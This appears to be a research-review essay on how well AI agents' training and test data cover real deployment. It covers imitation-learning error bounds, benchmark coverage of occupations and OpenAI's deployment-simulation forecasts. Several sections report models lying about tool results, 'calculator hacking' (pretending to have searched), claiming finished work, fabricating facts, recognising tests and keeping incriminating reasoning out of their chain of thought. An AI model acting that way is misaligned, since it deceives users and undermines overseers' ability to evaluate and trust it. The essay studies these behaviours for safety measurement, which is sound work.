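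OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, and another on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. After both models had learned to reason about mathematics and code, the first did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the two did not differ consistently on more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The documents did not explain a constitution, and neither model had any safety training afterwards, which may be why the result differs from Anthropic's.

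Fine-tuning can also easily override what a model learns from documents. In another of Baines and colleagues' experiments, every fine-tuning example was consistent with both following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, a model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen in violation of the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. The model could still recite the charter, and its stated preference was for following rules over making a profit. Counting the examples that agreed with each clause would have shown almost no difference between the two datasets, so an audit also has to look for examples that contradict a principle.

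None of these experiments trained a model on some conflicts between principles and tested it on others, so it is unknown how many of the 190 pairs a developer with 20 principles could safely leave out of the training data.

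## Coverage of multi-step work with tools

An agent's training data can include every kind of request that users make and still leave out most of the situations the agent encounters. Each step depends on what happened earlier, such as which file the agent opened, what the search returned, or whether the order went through. Two agents given the same request can therefore be in completely different situations ten steps later.

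*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated retailer of computer parts. GPT-5.2 had to find all orders for a product in November, using a search tool that returns at most ten results per call. The tool returned ten orders, going back only to November 18, and the model reported them as the complete list. The request and the tool were both ordinary, but the model went wrong because it didn't recognise that a full page of results probably meant there were more.

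### What a situation consists of

The agent that looks up patients' records and enters medication orders faces a situation with at least six parts at each step. Any of these parts can differ from the training data while the others match it.

| Part | Common in training | Possible in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Enter a new order | Change another ward's order |
| History so far | Every step has worked | The agent has already entered the order once |
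| Tool | A familiar database | A new version with different field names |
| State of files and accounts | One complete record | Two records for the same patient |
| Permissions | The agent can read and write | The agent can only read |
| Error conditions | None | The connection drops just after the agent submits the order |

If each part had only five variants, they would combine in 15,625 ways. Many of these combinations would call for the same action, so the data don't have to include an example of each. But some combinations matter a lot. For example, trying again after a dropped connection is usually sensible, but not if the first attempt went through and a second would give a patient a double dose.

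Errors and missing permissions are common in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 12% of the cases where Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work on its own, it lacked credentials or access it needed. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) analysed 153 sessions in which curators of biological databases used the same agent at a workshop. The sessions averaged about 38 tool calls, and 49% contained at least one failure that the researchers could classify.

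### How errors compound

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the policy's total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the chance that the learner chooses a different action from the expert at step t, in the states that the expert reaches, and let ε be the average of these chances over all steps. Until its first mistake, the learner is still on the expert's path, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that, the learner may be in states that no demonstration contains, and the argument assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. That adds at most T, so

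extra cost ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε.

For a 100-step task with an error rate of 0.001 per step, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 units of cost, out of a possible 100. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound.

A learner can reach the bound exactly. If it has a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards, its average error rate over the 100 steps is still 0.001. If that mistake ruins the whole run, the expected number of ruined steps is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If mistakes are instead equally likely at every step, and the first one ruins the rest of the run, the expected number is about 4.9.

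Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner trains on the expert's demonstrations, then attempts the task itself. The expert records what they would have done in each state the learner reached. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. Over time, the dataset comes to include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

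The bound is now uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, and u is the largest loss a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the bound for the same example is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

This comparison slightly favors DAgger because it uses the same error rate for two different sets of states. An error rate of 0.001 is probably harder to achieve in the confusing states that follow a mistake than on the expert's path. The value of u also depends on the task. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, even an expert may be unable to recover, and u could be as high as 100, which brings the bound back to 10. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls customers' agents made through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 100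 calls would contain 0.8 irreversible calls on average.

DAgger also needs an expert who can say what to do in each of these states. In ReTerm, the method for terminal agents described earlier, the expert is a stronger model. Deployed products also produce some corrections through ordinary use. In Claude Code, 32% of human interruptions were made to supply missing technical context or a correction. However, these corrections cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

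### When the quadratic growth disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that ordinary imitation can do much better than the T² bound suggests. The paper analyses training with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which is −log p when the learner gives the expert's action probability p. Added up over a trajectory, these losses equal the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising the loss therefore limits the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at any point in the run.

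Suppose there are n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Ignoring constants, the older analysis bounds the average error per *step* by log|Π|/n, while the new one bounds the chance of a mistake anywhere in the *run* by the same quantity. If log|Π|/n is 0.001, the bound on total loss over a 100-step task is 100² × 0.001 = 10 under the older analysis and 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 under the new one. The new bound matches the figure for DAgger but requires no corrections from the expert.

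The result requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same state and a learner that uses the same parameters at every step. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. Quadratic growth can also be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random, unless mistakes are recoverable.

Language models share their parameters across steps, but their demonstrations come from many people, or from models that sample their actions. The assumption that the learner could represent the expert's policy is also sometimes doubtful. If a pharmacist phoned the ward before approving an order, and the transcript doesn't mention the call, no model can learn from the transcript when to approve such orders.

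In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's loss relative to the maximum reward did not grow with the length of the task. Results for small language models were similar but less clear-cut. These experiments and both bounds concern agents that work in the same environment as the expert. If a hospital replaces its database after the demonstrations are complete, neither bound applies, because even the expert would now encounter states that the demonstrations don't cover.

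### How many runs meet an uncovered step

Suppose a developer examines a log of an agent's work and finds that the training data fail to cover 0.5% of the steps. If each step is uncovered independently of the others, the chance that a 100-step run contains at least one such step is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Many runs are shorter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four user prompts, each setting off around ten actions on average, though sometimes over 100. For a session of 40 actions, the same formula gives a chance of 18%. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners that Mehta and colleagues cite, 68% of deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. The chance for ten steps is about 5%.

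But steps in the same run are rarely independent. An agent that opens an unfamiliar program may spend its next ten steps there. If 0.5% of steps are uncovered and they always come in blocks of ten, with at most one block per run, only 5% of 100-step runs contain any. The share of affected runs could be as low as 0.5%, if those runs are uncovered from start to finish, or as high as 50%, if no run has more than one uncovered step. Because the per-step figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, a developer should count affected runs directly.

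When uncovered steps occur in blocks, fewer runs look risky, but the affected runs may be much worse. An agent can often recover from one strange error message. It's less likely to get through ten unfamiliar steps in a row, particularly if it caused the problem and each attempted fix makes the situation less familiar.

Because steps within a run are not independent, a developer can also infer less from a log than its number of steps suggests. Suppose a log contains 100 runs of 100 steps each, and no step involves an expired password. If the developer treats each run as one observation, the rule of three implies that expired passwords could affect up to about 3% of runs. Applying the rule to all 10,000 steps would give a limit of 0.03% of steps, but only by treating them as independent observations.

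Counting runs requires a log that shows which steps belong together. Anthropic cannot reliably group API requests from its customers' agents into sessions, so it analyses each tool call in isolation. It can follow complete sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product, used mostly for software engineering.

### Mapping agent benchmarks to occupations

Nobody can list every state an agent might reach, so researchers have started with the coarser question of which kinds of work appear in agent tasks at all. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, March 2026) mapped 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

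The study used two classifications. One sorts work into 23 job families, such as legal or management, with occupations and specific duties below them. The other lists 41 work activities, which the study calls skills, such as getting information or coordinating with others. GPT-5 mapped each task in a sample of 10,288 to every category that applied. When people checked 90 of these mappings, they agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

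Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families in the domain classification (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities in the skill classification (85.4%). The measure is therefore much coarser than the study's total of 1,016 occupations might suggest. A category also counts as covered after a single example, so a benchmark could cover the whole legal family with one task about a parking fine.

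Coverage looks worse when measured by the number of examples per category. Most examples belonged to computing and mathematics, which the study puts at 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for only 1.4% of examples and law for 0.3% (about 60), although the study classifies 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. The activities covered were mostly getting information and working with computers, with little interaction with other people. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers favour tasks that are easy to specify and check.

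The map describes benchmarks, and developers may train agents on quite different tasks that they don't publish. It also omits most of the parts of a situation listed in the earlier table. Two accounting tasks fall into the same category even if one has a clean spreadsheet and the other has a locked file and two conflicting versions. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, was designed partly to fill such gaps. Its tasks involve an average of 2.4 programs or services, compared with 1.35 in the original OSWorld. They also include environments that change while the agent works and facts about the current state that the agent has to infer, which earlier benchmarks rarely tested.

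Employment is only one possible target. By the count in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), computing and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of Claude usage but 4% of US employment, while management made up 4% of sessions and 7% of employment. If 1.4% of benchmark tasks concern management, the density ratio is 5 when the target is the workforce but about 2.9 when it is current use of Claude. A developer who wants to serve today's users therefore has less reason to worry about the emphasis on programming than one who hopes every office will soon use agents.

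### What people delegate to agents

Data on deployed agents in 2026 confirm that software dominates, though its share depends on whether one counts tool calls or requests. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, Anthropic classified nearly half as software engineering, and no other field had more than a few percent. The sample overrepresents tasks with many calls, since a programming task with 100 calls counts 20 times as much as a customer-service task with five, even if each is a single request.

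Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 public tools that agents can connect to. Software tools made up 67% of them but 90% of downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Usage was estimated from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Each change an agent makes can create states that its training data don't cover.

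Other products have a different mix of tasks. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser and found that people used it for shopping, travel, learning and job searches as well as office work. A log from a coding agent would be a poor substitute for this traffic.

Chat logs are also a poor substitute for agent traffic. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) studied about 888,000 skill files from GitHub. A skill file tells an agent how to carry out a kind of task, so it shows that someone intended to delegate that task. The study measured how similar the files' descriptions were to nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks, then averaged the scores for each occupation. The resulting ranking of occupations was closer to estimates of what AI can technically do than to records of what people discuss with chatbots. People who publish skill files are mostly technical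 early adopters, so the ranking may not describe ordinary workers.

The mix of tasks also changes quickly. In Claude Code, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. A training set that exactly matched the October mix would have had about half the April share of writing and data analysis.

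Tasks are getting longer as well. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. The number of users grew fastest outside software development. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to reach an unfamiliar state, even if its training data cover each step as well as before.

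### Does practice in one environment carry over?

A developer cannot build a copy of every workplace, so it matters whether training in one environment helps in others. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI tested this with CoreCraft, a simulated retailer the company built. It has more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other records, which the agent handles with 23 tools. They trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model, on 1,000 customer-support tasks written by experts. On 150 other tasks from the same retailer, the model's success rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

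The model also improved on three outside benchmarks. It gained 4.5 percentage points on a test of calling several functions at once, 7.4 on customer service for a different simulated retailer, and 6.8 (about seven more tasks completed) on Tool Decathlon, which has 108 long tasks across 32 applications. The last result is the most interesting because those applications have little to do with selling computer parts.

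So some of what the model learned was not specific to the retailer. Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the environment's realism, varied tasks and detailed scoring criteria. But they didn't train a second model on a simpler environment, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered, or whether any similar amount of practice with tools would have worked. It also doesn't show whether several environments are better than one. A direct test would be to train one model on 1,000 tasks from a single company and another on 100 tasks from each of ten, then compare them on an eleventh company.

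The materials in an environment matter as well as the tasks. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from real records and had two industry experts write eight tasks based on events at the company. In one condition, the agent could see everything the employee doing the task would see, which was 775 files for some jobs. In the other, it saw only the files one of the experts had chosen for the task, typically about nine. The task, tools and scoring were the same in both conditions.

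Three agents completed 192 runs in total. With the chosen files, they met 76.7% of the scoring criteria, compared with 68.0% when they had access to everything (the 95% interval for the difference is 1.0 to 15.6 points). They did better mainly because they found the necessary evidence more often, 90.4% of the time instead of 72.8%. Once they found it, they did about equally well in both conditions.

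Using the files chosen by experts did not always make a task easier. On one task, defending a validation study, agents scored 13 points lower with the chosen files, although they found the evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records that help to interpret the evidence. The two experts chose different files for five of the eight tasks. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the score by 6.6 points on average, a third of the gap between the best and worst agents.

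An occupational map would treat all these versions as the same task, but a training set built from the chosen files would contain almost no examples of searching through hundreds of irrelevant documents, which is a large part of the job. The experiment covered one company and varied only the test, so it doesn't show how much worse an agent would perform if it trained on the tidier version. *Work Agents*, a survey from October 2026, lists which work settings an agent should practise in as an open question, and proposes judging the answer by how well the agent does in settings where it hasn't practised.

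## Testing a model on recorded deployment conversations

A developer can estimate how often a new model will fail without measuring how well its training data cover deployment. The developer takes a random sample of real conversations, has the new model write the next response in each, and counts the failures. In the chatbot example, this would give the correct deployment error rate of about 7%, instead of the 3.25% from a test set with the training mix. The sample already has the deployment mix, so the developer doesn't need density ratios.

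A test on recorded deployment conversations can cover deployment well, whatever the training data contain. A good result on medication questions doesn't show that the training data covered them, since the model may have generalised from other subjects. But the failure rate is often what matters when deciding whether to release a model.

### The five steps

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call deployment simulation, at OpenAI. The developer draws a uniform random sample of user messages from a product's recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to the sampled message. The new model then writes the next response in an environment as close as possible to the real product. Finally, an automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.

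The developer adds any important new kinds to the list, fixes the instructions for the model that grades the responses, and calculates how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast. Finally, after release, the developer applies the same graders to real traffic to check whether the list was complete, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

The new model writes only one response per conversation, and an older model wrote any earlier ones. The simulation may therefore miss problems that build up as users adapt to the new model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns but did not find that this meaningfully improved the estimates.

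### Sample size and detection

A handwritten test covers only the situations its writers think of. A growing random sample of traffic will eventually include every kind of situation that occurs in that traffic, so Williams and colleagues argue that coverage depends largely on how many conversations are simulated and whether the audit can recognise a failure. If a failure occurs in one response in 50,000, a sample of 200,000 has a 98% chance of containing it at least once. But such a sample will contain only about four examples on average, which an audit could easily overlook.

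Williams and colleagues assumed that there were at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour, and that their audit would find any new kind with at least ten examples in the sample. They calculated that a sample of 700,000 conversations would have a 95% probability of containing at least ten examples of every new kind with a rate of at least 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. This minimum rate is almost seven times the limit that the rule of three would give for a single kind of failure and a perfect audit.

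There is little evidence of how well the audit works, because the team knows of only one new kind of misalignment that appeared in ChatGPT during the period they studied. This was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The audit found this behaviour when the team later simulated GPT-5.1's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would find something rare.

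### How accurate were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It covered only the versions that reason before they answer. GPT-5 graded the responses in 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool returned.

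The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used difficult prompts, which were real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used these in its safety reports, but they covered only nine of the categories. The other was to assume that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

Across three releases, 13 of the rates that both the simulation and the difficult prompts could predict changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts for seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the prompts predicted no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

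A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so accuracy over all 27 changes, large and small, is a better guide to how far a developer could have trusted a forecast. The simulation's forecasts were right for 20 of the changes (74%), and forecasts from the difficult prompts were right for 16 (59%).

The predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 20 categories and three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for predictions that reuse GPT-5.2's rates.

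The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

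Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of failures. The simulation did better than the previous rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). Common behaviours influence this average most. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled out its large advantage on lying about tools.

The simulation was most useful when rates changed substantially. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. When a rate hardly changes, the previous rate is already an accurate forecast, and any bias in the simulation makes its forecast worse.

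The simulation did better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). These forecasts came from a version of the simulation that the team improved after GPT-5.4's release, and the team registered them before any of its members had looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, which made the simulation compare less favorably. The original forecasts, registered before the release, did not significantly beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

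OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as the simulation had predicted. The forecast was an 85% fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' requests have changed or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, once these existed. Write S(old) for the simulated failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, S(new) for the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations, and R for the rate observed in GPT-5.4's real deployment. Then

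S(old) / R = [S(old) / S(new)] × [S(new) / R].

The first factor on the right is the error from changed conversations, because the model and the environment are the same in both simulations. The other factor is the error from the environment. If the old conversations make a failure look half as common as it is, and the environment makes it look twice as common, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

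The environment contributed much more to the largest errors than the change in conversations did. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated responses with different software from what serves real users. They have since corrected this.

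The simulation was more faithful by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026. In its system card, OpenAI reports a median environment error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. The method depends on checking forecasts after release, so it needs to stay the same long enough for that check. But the team had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

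For the GPT-5.6 forecasts, the team also handled the environment error differently, by running both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in the simulation and comparing their rates. If the environment makes a behaviour look half as common for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. Using this comparison, the team predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. The comparison would be misleading if the environment affected the two models differently, for example because only one of them often used a tool that worked badly in the simulation.

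### What the small effect of changed prompts shows

The old and new conversations came from the same product only a few months apart (December and January for GPT-5.2, March for GPT-5.4), so the users and their requests were probably very similar. The decomposition is therefore weak evidence that changes in what users ask matter little.

A change in the mix of requests also affects the overall failure rate only if the model fails more often on some requests than others. If q(x) is the old share of request x, q′(x) its new share and e(x) the model's failure rate on it, the error in the forecast is

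Σ [q′(x) − q(x)] e(x).

This can be close to zero either because the shares hardly changed or because the changes involved requests on which the model fails about equally often. You can't tell which from the study's totals for each category.

The chatbot example shows how inaccurate a forecast could be for new users. A simulation based on the public's requests predicts an error rate of 7%. If the hospital adopts the chatbot and 60% of requests concern medication, the error rate is about 25%, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 3.6 even if the simulated environment is perfect. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT's recent conversations were a good guide to its next few months, but not that they would represent a new group of users. It also provides no evidence about whether the training prompts covered the requests of existing or new users.

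Even within one product, failure rates depend on the period from which conversations are sampled. For GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they typically varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model may have caused some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

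### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of real conversations over specially written tests is that they don't look like tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, but never when it does. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is only 0.1%. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model may act carelessly if it believes that nothing in the environment is real. In March 2026, OpenAI said that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

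Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could distinguish real use from tests by showing complete transcripts to another copy of the model and asking which each one was. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out what the model could do.

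A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unless asked, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

According to a comment in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models in real use also sometimes mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. A simulation in which every tool works perfectly would therefore leave out both the errors and the suspicion they sometimes cause.

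The simulation looks less convincing with a newer model and a more complicated environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding-agent tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the team excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

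That is reassuring, but the check removes only cases where a model wrote down its suspicion. The system card also reports that Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. Apollo Research tested Astra with its own scenarios and found awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

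### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. On average, the predicted rates of misbehavior for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the predictions came from recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

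This is better than one might expect from conversations that were two to three years old. Averages over many kinds of request may be fairly similar in both sources even when individual topics differ. The result is consistent with the large differences in topic between WildChat and other services, because a model can misstate its certainty about almost any subject.

The blog post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, June 2026) gives different figures because it includes two more models, o3 and GPT-5, and uses 19 categories. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, so old conversations can reveal failures that did not exist when users wrote them.

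Some failures are hard to identify without the model's chain of thought, which outsiders usually can't see. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

WildChat was much less useful for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as claiming to have finished work or lying about tools. They report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. These six make up most of the eight misalignment categories, so the figure can't be on the same scale as the average of 3.6, and its exact size means little. But a separate measure that accounts for sampling noise also showed significantly larger errors. WildChat consists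 mostly of short conversations without tools, and even ChatGPT's traffic contains far fewer agent tasks than Codex's.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating high-stakes test scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (correlation 0.97). WildChat prompts may therefore measure a general tendency that also matters in dangerous situations. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about dangerous behaviour.

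### Simulating the tools an agent uses

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the new model may run commands that the old one didn't, and the log doesn't contain their results. Connecting the new model to the real tools would provide those results, but the test could then cause the harm it is meant to predict, such as entering a wrong dose.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model produce the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, using GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools and GPT-5.5 as the new agent. The simulator had access to

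- the original record, so that a repeated command could get the same result or the same error
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only versions of online services

A judge model then saw the real continuation and the simulated one, in random order, and had to identify the real one. When the simulation used none of these resources, the judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. When it used all of them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Each resource also helped on its own.

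The 49.5% depends on the judge, which was another copy of GPT-5.4. In the simulations for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and it chose the simulated version 42% and 42.6% of the time. Simulating a model on its own recorded tasks is a better test of whether the agent misbehaves as often as it would in reality, which these figures don't measure directly. When the team did this with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use.

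The simulation is likely to become less reliable as the new agent's actions diverge from the old one's. If the new agent tries a completely different way to fix a program, there may be no recorded response for the simulator to copy. The simulator can run commands on the copied code, but it has to predict how an outside service would have reacted to a change.

### What recorded conversations leave out

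The test will still probably miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more often and correct for this afterwards. If the developer made medication questions ten times as common in the test, for example, each failure on them would count as a tenth of a failure. This only helps with risks if the developer knows which kinds of conversations are likely to contain them.

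Old conversations may also fail to elicit problems with new abilities. If a chatbot becomes able to order medicines, the log will contain few requests to order any, because earlier versions could not do it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after such a change, and they recommend using it to supplement adversarial tests.

The ChatGPT sample also left out a lot of current use. It included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and everything sent through the API. Hospital staff with a business account would be missing from the sample, however many conversations the team simulated. The coding-agent simulations have a similar limitation, because OpenAI's employees may give an agent different tasks and permissions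 than its customers do.

Outside auditors can replay only public logs, such as WildChat. All of WildChat's conversations were with older OpenAI models, so Williams and colleagues don't know whether it would predict the behavior of other companies' models as well as it predicted the behavior of OpenAI's.

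## What an uncovered situation implies for trust

Hospital staff may be missing from both a chatbot's training prompts and the recorded conversations on which its developer tests it. The developer then has to decide whether to trust the model with their questions anyway. A natural argument against doing so has three premises:

1. The training data contain few or no examples of this kind of situation.
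2. Without such examples, the data cannot guarantee that the model will behave well in it.
3. Nobody should trust a model without such a guarantee.

### From missing data to distrust

Whether the data contain examples of a situation depends on how finely the developer sorts situations. The premise that guarantees don't extend to uncovered situations is the most secure, because the data alone can't show what happens in a situation they don't include. An assumption can restore the guarantee, for example that the reward depends only on features the data cover, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

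The last premise is too strict. By that standard, nobody could trust a language model even on well-covered questions, because the theoretical bounds are usually too loose to guarantee anything useful there either. The developer needs an estimate of how often the model will fail. Missing data remove one reason for confidence, but they don't make that estimate high. The argument would work if models usually failed where their data were missing, but the evidence for that is mixed.

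Pre-training is the main reason a model can behave well in an uncovered situation. A model that has learned from medical textbooks has some knowledge of insulin pumps, and post-training on other medical questions may be enough to make it use that knowledge carefully. InstructGPT could answer questions about code even though its fine-tuning data contained very few such questions. But safety training can transfer unevenly to languages and formats that are rare in its data.

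A reward can also stay accurate on new responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on rewards from a judge that had been calibrated without any of that model's answers. As the answers changed during training, the model could have moved toward ones that the judge overrated. But over 25,600 answers per run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy. All the questions had an answer key, so the result may not apply to questions of taste or ethics.

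### When reward models move to another dataset

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* measured how much accuracy reward models lose on preferences from another source, using six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. To imitate people supervising a model more capable than themselves, the team trained a model of one to two billion parameters on half of a dataset's labels, had it label the other half, and trained an eight-billion-parameter student on those new labels. They tested each student on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category. They also trained models of the student's size on the original labels for comparison.

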